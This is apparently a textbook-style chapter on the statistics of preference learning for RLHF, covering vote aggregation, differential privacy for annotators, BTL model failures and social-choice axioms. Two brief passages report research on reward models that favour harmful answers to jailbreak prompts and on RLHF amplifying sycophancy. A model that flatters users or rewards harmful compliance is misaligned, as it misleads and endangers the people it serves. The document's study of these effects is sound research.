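Sun and colleagues observed that most preference datasets contain one recorded judgment per pair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual format as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response.

Some datasets hold several labels per pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, needed such data to study disagreement and used four public datasets:

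| Dataset | Pairs | Average labels per pair | Average share agreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (subset) | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (scores from models) | 76% |

The shares in the last column exaggerate agreement when there are few labels. With random coin flips, the average share matching the majority is 69% for four flips and 75% for three, so the figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are not evidence of strong agreement. MultiPref's figure is below the coin-flip level, probably because annotators could declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 26% of the labels as ties in a slightly filtered version of that dataset.

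Researchers often discard the extra labels. *ResponseRank* kept one randomly chosen label out of four in its experiments to imitate typical RLHF data. Halpern and colleagues report that developers usually reduce several votes to the majority decision. AI-labeled datasets can lose information in the same way. In *TaP* (2025), at least five language models judge each pair, and the response with the higher combined score is marked as preferred.

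Training on majority votes makes estimated reward differences too large. If the true difference is 1, a single label favors the better answer 73% of the time, the majority of three labels 82%, and the majority of seven 91%. A model trained on these majority decisions would estimate differences of 1.53 and 2.32. A dataset that mixes pairs with different numbers of votes would combine rewards on different scales. Keeping every vote avoids this problem and requires no additional labels.

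Even when all the votes are used, many success rates are 0 or 1. If the true difference in reward is 1, four independent labels all agree 29% of the time. With one label per pair, every success rate is 0 or 1, and we can no longer tell from the counts which pairs are reliable.

When actions are rarely compared, precise reward estimates have to come from features that many pairs share. Suppose a reward model uses 768 fixed features and has one label for each of MultiPref's 9,413 pairs. If the answers are close in quality, the typical standard error of a reward difference among the compared pairs is about √(4 × 768/9,413), or 0.57. Using all four labels per pair would reduce it to 0.29 if they were independent. These figures are averages, and errors can be much larger for features that rarely differ between compared answers.

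A rare feature can cause the same problem as the rare action in the 1,000-to-1 example. Suppose only one pair in a dataset contains an answer in verse. That pair's label determines the sign of the weight on verse, and maximum likelihood makes the weight infinite. If the annotator happened to prefer the verse, the reward model would rank verse first on every prompt. Early stopping or a prior would keep the weight finite, but a policy trained on the rewards might still learn to write in verse.

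A developer can look for such features without buying new labels by computing zᵀV⁻¹z from the comparison data, where z is the difference in features between an answer that the trained policy favors and a common answer to the same prompt. If the features are right, a value of 0.01 means that the data are as informative about this difference as a hundred direct comparisons, and a value of 1 means that they are as informative as one.

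## Adding noise to success rates to protect annotators

If only one annotator compared a pair, its success rate is that person's answer. More comparisons of the pair hide individual answers better, but not completely. Someone who knows 99 of the 100 labels for actions 1 and 2 in the running example can work out the last one from the success rate of 0.73. Xia and Gu (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* that published rankings can also reveal individual preferences, even when the comparisons stay secret.

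Some of these preferences are sensitive. Chen and Tan give the example of users whose choices between two answers suggest which political party they support. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes investment advisers who reveal their strategies and attitudes to risk when they rate a model's recommendations. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) cites a survey in which 98 students compared extreme statements about immigrants.

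### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about one piece of data. The algorithm adds enough randomness that changing a single label hardly changes the probability of any result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one label, let M be the algorithm, and let Z be any set of possible results. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private for labels if, for every such D, D′ and Z,

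P(M(D) ∈ Z) ≤ exp(ε) P(M(D′) ∈ Z) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.9 and δ = 0, no result can be more than exp(0.9) ≈ 2.46 times as likely under one label as under the other. Someone who thought both labels equally likely can therefore be at most 71% sure of the true one after seeing the result.

The second parameter, δ, allows occasional failures. Chen and Tan's simulation uses δ = 0.2, which is so permissive that an algorithm could publish each annotator's label with probability 0.2 and still satisfy the definition. Zhang and colleagues use δ = 0.00001.

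The definition protects only the labels. Prompts, answers and comparison counts stay public, so the weights used in least squares need no noise. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that prompts and answers can be sensitive too, and protects them together with the label.

### Noise that shrinks with the count

Changing one label adds or removes one win, so it moves the pair's success rate by exactly 1/n, where n is the pair's own count. The noise only has to hide a change of that size. Chen and Tan add an independent normal variable to each success rate, with mean zero and

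variance = 2 log(1.25/δ) / (εn)².

Each label affects only one pair, so the noise on that pair's success rate is enough to protect the label. With ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.13/n, where n is the number of times the pair is compared. This is like miscounting the wins by about two, however large n is. The sampling error shrinks more slowly with n, and is 0.44/√n at a reward difference of 1.

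| Comparisons of the pair | Standard deviation of the added noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.140 |
| 23 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

The added noise is the larger of the two errors only with fewer than 23 comparisons. With δ = 0.00001, the noise's standard deviation rises to 5.4/n, and it remains the larger error up to about 147 comparisons.

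Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, is a better choice at these settings. Cai and colleagues use it to protect each action's total wins. Applied to a single pair's success rate, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/(εn), or 1.57/n, would give ε = 0.9 with δ = 0. This is a stronger guarantee than normal noise gives, and it takes less noise. The heavier tails matter only when errors must become extremely rare.

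### Through clipping and least squares

The rest of the algorithm is the same as RL-LOW. It clips the noisy success rates, takes their log-odds and combines them with the usual weights. These steps don't use the true labels again, so they can't weaken the privacy guarantee. Chen and Tan call this version DP-RL-LOW.

Clipping is necessary here because noise can push a success rate below 0 or above 1, where log-odds are undefined. In the running example, the noisy success rate for actions 1 and 3 exceeds 1 about 3% of the time. With rewards between −1 and 1, clipping changes this rate about 10% of the time. For actions 1 and 2, which have 100 comparisons, clipping almost never has an effect.

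Taking log-odds magnifies the noise by about 1/(p(1 − p)), as it does the sampling error. The noise in a least squares estimate therefore has a variance of roughly

[2 log(1.25/δ)/ε²] × Σ u_e² / (n_e p_e(1 − p_e))²,

where u_e is the weight on pair e. For actions 1 and 3, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.19. Combined with the sampling error of 0.28, it raises the standard error of their reward difference to about 0.33.

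More than half of the added variance comes from the ten direct comparisons, even though their weight is only one sixth. RL-LOW's weights are designed for errors whose variance falls like 1/n, but the variance of the privacy noise falls like 1/n², so pairs with few comparisons should get even less weight. Halving the weight on the direct comparisons would lower the standard error to about 0.32. The gain is small here but would be larger in a dataset with many rarely compared pairs.

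### Why the exponential rate survives

Chen and Tan prove that for large enough n, now the total number of labels, the expected simple regret of DP-RL-LOW is at most

exp(−C × min[n/H, (n/H_DP)²]).

C depends only on the reward bound L, and H is the same hardness as without privacy. The second hardness, H_DP, measures the effect of the noise:

H_DP = max of √(log(1.25/δ) Σ(u_e/N_e)²) / (ε × gap),

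where N_e is each pair's share of the comparisons, u_e is its weight for the difference between an action and the best one, and the maximum is over all inferior actions. (The printed definition has √ε where the proof gives ε. At ε = 0.9 this hardly matters, but at ε = 0.01 it understates H_DP tenfold.)

The result follows from the two variances. The chance that an error reverses the sign of a gap Δ is roughly exp(−Δ²/(2 × variance)). Write the variance as a/n + b/n², where the first term is the sampling error and the second is the privacy noise. The exponent is then

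−nΔ² / (2(a + b/n)).

As n grows, b/n goes to zero and the exponent approaches the one without privacy. For small n, b/n is larger than a, and the exponent grows roughly like n².

For large datasets, privacy leaves the exponential rate of the regret unchanged, which Chen and Tan describe as privacy "for free", but the regret stays higher than it would be without privacy. The table gives exact values for two actions with a reward difference of 1, where the algorithm picks the action whose noisy success rate is above one half.

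| Comparisons | Wrong choice without noise | Wrong choice with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.00005% | 0.0003% |

As the number of comparisons per pair grows, the privacy noise multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by a factor that levels off at about nine. Offsetting this takes a fixed number of extra comparisons per pair, about 18, which is trivial for a pair with a thousand comparisons but impractical for a pair with one.

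A dataset with many labels can still be small in this sense. If 10,000 prompts have unrelated answers and two labels each, the noise is as damaging for each prompt as it would be in a dataset of two labels. When pairs share features, the independent noise partly averages out across them, but the amount added to each pair stays the same.

When Chen and Tan compare privacy settings in their simulation, each pair has only five comparisons. The noise on each success rate then has a standard deviation of 0.43, about twice the sampling error. If we ignore clipping, the noise raises the standard error of a typical estimated reward difference from 0.21 to about 0.45, which equals the largest gap in the simulation. For the noise to be no larger than the sampling error, each of the 90 pairs would need about 18 comparisons, or about 1,600 in all.

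Chen and Tan's results fit this calculation. DP-RL-LOW approached RL-LOW as n grew, and they observe that matching RL-LOW at small ε and δ may take far more data.

### Flipping labels at random

DP-RL-LOW protects annotators from people who see its results, but the developer still holds their true answers. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) also covers annotators who don't trust the developer. Each of their labels passes through a randomizer before anyone else sees it. The randomizer keeps the label with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) and otherwise flips it. With ε = 0.9 and δ = 0, it keeps 71% of labels and flips 29%.

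Flipping makes preferences look weaker than they are. If f is the probability of a flip, an action that truly wins with probability p appears to win with probability f + (1 − 2f)p. A true success rate of 73% becomes about 60%, and the log-odds fall from 0.995 to 0.39. Since f is known, an analyst can undo this on average:

corrected success rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − 2f).

Chowdhury and colleagues build the same correction into the training loss. For each label, let p be the model's probability for the recorded winner. They replace the usual loss, −log p, with

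−(1 − f) log p + f log(1 − p).

For a single pair, this loss has its minimum at the corrected success rate. The loss also works with shared features, where each pair may have only one label. Ordinary maximum likelihood can also account for the flips, but its loss may not be convex, and the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for it applies only when ε is large enough.

The correction magnifies the sampling error. At ε = 0.9 and a true difference of 1, reaching the same precision takes about seven times as many comparisons with flipped labels as with unflipped ones, however large the dataset is. With two actions and flipped labels, the chance of a wrong choice is 8% after 50 comparisons and 2.5% after 100, far higher than with noisy success rates. Chowdhury and colleagues find that flipping adds an error of order 1/(ε√n) for small ε, while noise added once by a trusted developer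 adds only about 1/(εn). Flipping also added more error in their simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 labels.

Flipping becomes the better method when every pair has only one label. It preserves the annotator's choice 71% of the time, whereas Chen and Tan's noise leaves the success rate on the correct side of one half only 59% of the time. Their method is therefore a poor fit for typical preference datasets, even if annotators trust the developer.

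A trusted developer can avoid this problem by adding noise to the likelihood instead of to each pair. Chowdhury and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss before minimizing it. For unrelated actions, the maximum likelihood condition then sets each action's expected wins equal to its actual wins plus noise, adjusted for a penalty on large rewards. This noise may have little effect on an action with hundreds of comparisons, even if each was with a different opponent. Cai and colleagues prove that a version with Laplace noise has the best possible worst-case error rate.

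Standard errors also have to account for the noise. Xia and Gu show that the usual confidence intervals remain valid for large, well-connected datasets but can be too narrow for small ones. They correct for the penalty and widen the intervals to allow for the Laplace noise. These adjustments use only the private estimates and public settings, so they reveal nothing more about the labels.

### Protecting all of one person's labels

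The guarantees so far protect one label at a time, but annotators usually give many. Suppose the 100 comparisons of actions 1 and 2 came from five people with 20 labels each. One person could change the success rate by 0.20, while a single label could change it by only 0.01. Hiding all of that person's labels requires 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 0.43, which makes a success rate of 0.73 almost meaningless.

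The problem is less severe if each person's 20 labels are on different pairs. Normal noise then has to grow by √20, to about 9.5 wins per pair, and Laplace noise by 20, to about 31. Normal noise is therefore better in this case, although it was worse for protecting a single label. Cai and colleagues use Laplace noise with scale L/ε on each action's total wins to protect a person's L comparisons. (The scale should be 2L/ε, because a changed label takes a win from one action and gives it to another. Their method for single comparisons includes the factor of two.)

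Flipping works especially badly when all of a person's labels must be protected together. For m labels, Zhang and colleagues' version of the method gives each one a privacy allowance of ε/m. With ε = 3 and ten labels per person, it flips 43% of them. For closely matched answers, all ten together carry as much information as 0.22 of an unprotected label. With 50 labels per person, the total falls to 0.045, so each additional label makes that person's contribution less useful.

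Zhang and colleagues propose a method, AUP-RLHF, that benefits from additional labels. At each training step, it averages the gradients from each person's labels. If people share the same preferences, the spread of these averages shrinks with m, at a rate of order 1/√m. The algorithm removes people whose averages lie far from the rest and adds noise in proportion to the expected spread. But people can be outliers because they disagree with the majority, and removing them biases the rewards towards the majority's view.

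In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people and 50 labels each, AUP-RLHF did better than flipping and two other private methods. When it was used to train a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 39% of the time at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. So training improved the summaries only at ε = 8, where the formal privacy guarantee is very weak because one result can be almost 3,000 times as likely under one set of answers as under another.

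*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and reports results close to those of non-private training when it protects individual labels. It leaves protecting a person's whole set of labels to future work. For noisy success rates, the simplest precaution is to spread each pair's comparisons over many people. If 100 people each label a pair once, nobody can change its success rate by more than 0.01, though protecting their labels on other pairs at the same time still takes more noise.

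## When preferences do not follow the model

The estimators so far assume that one reward per action explains all the labels. If so, the true log-odds along any route between two actions in the comparison graph sum to the difference between their rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that some set of rewards reproduces the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs.

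In the running example, the discrepancy of 1.08 between the two routes from action 1 to action 3 is only 1.5 standard errors, which is not enough to reject the model. But the labels also provide little support for the model, because a test on a dataset of this size would fail to detect a true discrepancy of 1.08 about two times in three. If action 1 had won 12 of 20 comparisons with action 3, instead of 6 of 10, there would have been just enough evidence to reject the model.

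A connected graph with A actions and E compared pairs has E − A + 1 independent cycles, and each allows one such check. The running example has one cycle. A prompt with only two answers has none, because for any success rate there is a reward difference that fits it. An analyst can still test the model across prompts by assuming shared features, but a poor fit might then mean only that the features are wrong.

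Additivity also doesn't guarantee that the rewards measure what the developer wants. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that the effects of a habit of favoring concise answers or familiar formats can add up perfectly along every route, and the fitted rewards then include those effects.

### Annotators who each follow the model

Pooling annotators can break additivity even when each annotator follows the BTL model. Suppose that for half the annotators, action 1's reward exceeds action 2's by 2, and action 2's exceeds action 3's by 2. The other half value all three actions equally and choose at random. In the pooled labels, action 1 beats action 2 in 69% of comparisons, and action 2 beats action 3 equally often. Under a single BTL model, action 1 would then beat action 3 in 83% of comparisons, but it wins only 74%. This happens because the sigmoid is nonlinear, so averaging the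 annotators' choice probabilities is not the same as averaging their rewards.

Disagreement can also create a cycle. Suppose three equal groups assign these rewards:

| Group | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each group has a clear order, but together they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each by 59%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were asked to apply.

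### How the counts change what is estimated

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, apart from a constant, the BTL training loss is an average of the KL divergences between the true and fitted probabilities for each pair. The average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. Maximum likelihood with unlimited data therefore minimizes

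Σ n(i,j) × KL(true probability for i and j, fitted probability for i and j).

If the model holds, some rewards reproduce the true preference probabilities for every pair of actions. Those rewards remain the best fit however often each pair is compared, so the comparison counts affect only the precision of the estimates. If the model fails, no rewards match every pair, and the fit gives more weight to errors on pairs that are compared more often. The counts then affect which rewards the method estimates, however many labels there are.

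Suppose action 1 beats action 2 with probability 0.6, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.9, and 1 beats 3 with probability 0.55. Action 1 might be a joke that divides annotators, while 2 and 3 are plain answers and 3 contains a mistake. These rates can come from people with consistent preferences, for example if 50% rank the actions 1, 2, 3, another 35% rank them 2, 3, 1, 10% rank them 3, 1, 2, and 5% rank them 2, 1, 3. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives these reward differences:

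| Comparison counts | 1 minus 2 | 2 minus 3 | 1 minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all pairs | −0.22 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Ten times as many of 1 and 2 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Ten times as many of 2 and 3 | −0.60 | 1.95 | 1.35 |
| Ten times as many of 1 and 3 | −0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Action 2 has the highest estimated reward when all pairs are compared equally often, but action 1 does when actions 1 and 2 are compared ten times as often as each other pair. The order changes when that ratio reaches 1.75. Least squares has the same problem. Without clipping, it puts action 2 ahead by 0.40 when the counts are equal and action 1 ahead by 0.29 when the ratio is ten.

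None of these differences is due to sampling error, so collecting more labels in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence interval around a number that depends on the design. Developers can also end up with the second design without deliberately choosing it. They get exactly its proportions if they draw both answers from a language model that writes answers 1 and 2 ten times as often as answer 3.

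*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related case with four answers in two groups, where the language model's output frequencies determine how often each pair of answers is compared. A statistic computed from the true log-odds favors one group, but the fitted rewards are higher on average in the other group.

### The Borda count

With equal counts, the fitted rewards order actions by average success rate, or Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result, which follows from the wins condition. When every pair has the same count, that condition is

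Σ_j σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ_j B(i,j),

where σ is the sigmoid and j runs over the other actions. Now add ½ to both sides, as if action i had also faced itself. Since σ(0) = ½, the left side becomes F(r(i)), where

F(x) = Σ_j σ(x − r(j)), with j running over all the actions.

F is the same increasing function for every action, so a higher success total means a higher reward. In the example, the totals are 1.15 for action 1, 1.30 for action 2 and 0.55 for action 3, so action 2 has the highest reward. Rewards follow the order of the totals even if preferences do not follow the BTL model. This also holds with a penalty on squared rewards, because the penalty only adds another increasing term to the left side.

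*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a version with unequal counts. If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, the fitted rewards rank answers by their chance of beating a random answer from that source. Changing the source can therefore change the ranking, even if nobody's preferences change.

The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values c at 2. Answer a has the highest average utility and beats each of the others in most comparisons. But b has the highest Borda count, because it beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time.

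No other method can always recover the average from these labels. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everybody. A second answer, worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, has an average of 1, while a third, worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, has an average of −1. Both beat the first answer half the time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even when two annotators each follow the BTL model, any method's error in the average reward difference can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the pooled success rate is 60%, both annotators may have a reward difference of 0.41, or one may have a difference of 10 and the other −1.39, which gives an average of 4.3.

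### Duplicated answers

Near-copies of an answer can also change the order. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often in the example above, and someone adds two near-copies of answer 2. Answer 1 now wins an average of 58.75% of its comparisons and answer 2 wins 57.5%, so answer 1 moves into first place. The copies lower answer 2's rank because they give its strongest opponent, answer 1, two more opponents that answer 1 usually beats.

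Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer barely changes any reward. They prove that standard maximum likelihood with a penalty on squared rewards doesn't have this property. Their alternative weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, and multiplies each pair's term in the likelihood by the two answers' weights. A copy takes most of its weight from the original, so the other answers are hardly affected. They prove that this version is robust if annotators assign similar rewards to similar answers and the dataset reflects the true success rates of every pair.

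In their experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator with different interests in food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The averages hardly changed with the weighted method. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in practice. The user also has to choose the space of answers and a measure of distance, and the target depends on both choices.

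### Voting axioms

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective is implicitly a rule for making collective decisions. If so, one can test each objective against the standards economists apply to voting rules.

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove two properties of maximum likelihood estimation with a free reward for each action. The first is a form of Pareto efficiency: if action a beats action b head to head, and has both more wins and fewer losses than b against every third action, then a never ranks below b. The second is monotonicity, meaning an extra win for a over b never lowers a's reward relative to any other action.

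Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood fails two other requirements. One, pairwise majority consistency, requires the fitted rewards to follow the majority preferences whenever those form a complete ranking. The example above violates this with equal counts, since majorities prefer 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, but the fit puts 2 first. They randomly drew three-action datasets with a consistent majority ranking and found violations in 16.6% of them. With equal counts, the exact figure is one in six. Real success rates are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, so the frequency in practice could be quite different.

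The other requirement, separability, is that if two datasets both rank a above c, the combined dataset should too. In their example, a beats c by 6 to 4 in each dataset. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1. Each dataset alone ranks a above c, but the combined dataset ranks c above a because the indirect evidence through b outweighs the direct comparisons. A developer who merges two batches of labels may therefore get an order that neither batch supports.

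Linear rewards can cause a more serious failure. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) assume that each annotator ranks all the answers by their own linear reward. They prove that minimizing the BTL loss, or any of a broad class of other convex losses, can then rank b above a even if every annotator prefers a. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency. Both failures can occur even when every pair is compared equally often. Because a few shared weights can't fit every pair, the fit with the lowest total loss may reverse a unanimous preference.

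Ge and colleagues design a rule that satisfies both requirements. They also prove that no rule with linear rewards can always respect unanimous preferences if it looks only at which action the majority prefers in each pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead computes rewards with a linear program, after deleting enough majority preferences to remove all cycles. It proves that the result satisfies both requirements as well as two others, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. (A Condorcet winner is an action that beats every other in a majority vote, and a Condorcet-consistent rule always picks it if there is one.)

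### Distortion

Axioms don't say how much harm a bad choice causes. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the BTL model, with a number β multiplying the utility differences. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

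(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

At β = 4.6, where a user picks their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time, this is 2.34.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose 19% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 4.6, A wins about half its comparisons with each other answer, and the other answers tie with one another. The success rates therefore don't distinguish A from the others, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and each other answer's is 0.08.

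For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or 5.5 at β = 4.6. If the policy has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example with three answers, one appears in almost all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it. How often each of the two answers that matter beats this one then determines their order. If the pairs can come from any distribution, the distortion has no upper limit.

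They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, because it compares new and highly ranked models more often. However, their results are worst cases and don't measure the distortion of any actual leaderboard.

### Reweighting and using success rates directly

The order of the rewards can be right even when their sizes are wrong. With equal counts, there are two conditions under which this order is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution for every action, except for some unusual distributions. The order is also right if any action that usually beats another does at least as well as that other action against every third action. The pool with random annotators meets this second condition, so its order stays right, although its reward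 differences shrink. The joke example fails it because action 1 usually beats action 2 but does much worse than action 2 against action 3.

This condition isn't enough when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose action 1 beats action 2 in 62% of comparisons, action 1 beats action 3 in 73%, action 3 beats action 4 in 73%, and action 2 beats action 4 in 95%. The success rates for the other two pairs can be chosen to satisfy the condition. But if annotators compare only actions 1 and 3, 3 and 4, and 2 and 4, the fitted reward for action 2 is about 1 higher than the fitted reward for action 1.

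An analyst can also choose what share of the comparisons each pair should have, then weight each pair's labels by that share divided by its actual share. In the design with ten times as many comparisons of actions 1 and 2, giving those labels a tenth of the weight of the others restores the equal-count result, with action 2 ahead by 0.22. Reweighting can't supply labels for pairs that nobody compared, and large weights on rarely compared pairs magnify their sampling error. It might be sensible to base the desired shares on the mixture of answers that users will see, although this mixture changes as the policy improves.

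Another option is to score actions by their success rates instead of estimating rewards. The simplest score is an action's average success rate against a fixed set of opponents with fixed weights. With equal weights, it is 57.5% for action 1 and 65% for action 2. The analyst averages the success rates of the pairs, so the number of comparisons for a pair affects only the precision of the estimate. Dividing an action's total wins by its total comparisons would make the score depend on those counts again.

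A maximal lottery instead uses the success rates to assign probabilities to the actions so that a random pick wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Three prefer blue to red to green, and two prefer red to green to blue. Red has the most pairwise wins, 7 to blue's 6, so RLHF would favor red. The maximal lottery always picks blue, the majority's first choice. Removing green would make RLHF favor blue too, even though everyone's preference between red and blue is unchanged.

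In the example with the joke, the maximal lottery always picks action 1, however many times each pair is compared. If action 3 beat action 1 55% of the time instead, the majority preferences would form a cycle, and the lottery would pick actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 73%, 9% and 18%. These figures use each pair's win rate minus its loss rate, as Gölz and colleagues do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the difference between the numbers of people who prefer each answer, which is equivalent when everyone ranks every answer. But if actions 1 and 2 were compared ten times as often as each other pair, using raw wins minus losses would change the probabilities to 28%, 3% and 69%.

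Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in their setting, and that a related training method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps this guarantee when the policy has to stay near the starting model. But computing a lottery requires a success rate for every pair, or a model that predicts it. The lottery can also be sensitive to small errors in success rates near one half, and confirming that a 55% success rate is above half takes about 400 comparisons.

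The choice between these rules is partly a value judgment. In the example with the joke, the maximal lottery picks an answer that 45% of people like less than the one with a mistake in it, while the Borda count picks an answer that most people like less than the joke. Neither rule can account for how strongly people hold these preferences.

### How well the model fits human labels

The best evidence here on human labels is indirect. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Instead of a single reward, their models give each answer a distribution of possible utilities. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the answers' average utilities:

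| Training labels | r², normal distributions | r², categorical distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest when the labels mix the two criteria, as expected if a single reward fits the mixture less well. But r² depends heavily on the type of distribution, so 0.89 is weak evidence that the BTL model fits the helpfulness labels. The variation r² leaves unexplained also includes randomness in people's choices, which the BTL model allows. None of these figures measures whether log-odds add across pairs, as the BTL model requires.

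Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels also affected how ordinary reward models ranked answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. Ranking answers by a low quantile of their utility distribution, which penalizes answers that score differently on the two criteria, reduced the rate to 13% in the categorical version.

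Some datasets fit the BTL model because of how they were constructed, so a good fit to them is not evidence about human preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one generator writes all the winning answers and another independently writes all the losing ones, the model holds exactly. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first generator's probability of writing it and the second's.

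A direct test of additivity needs at least three answers to the same prompt and repeated labels on every pair. If the three answers are of similar quality, about 95 labels per pair (285 in total) give an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy of 1 in the log-odds. Different people should supply the labels, and the dataset should record who gave each one, so that if additivity fails, the analyst can check whether it holds within groups of annotators who tend to agree.
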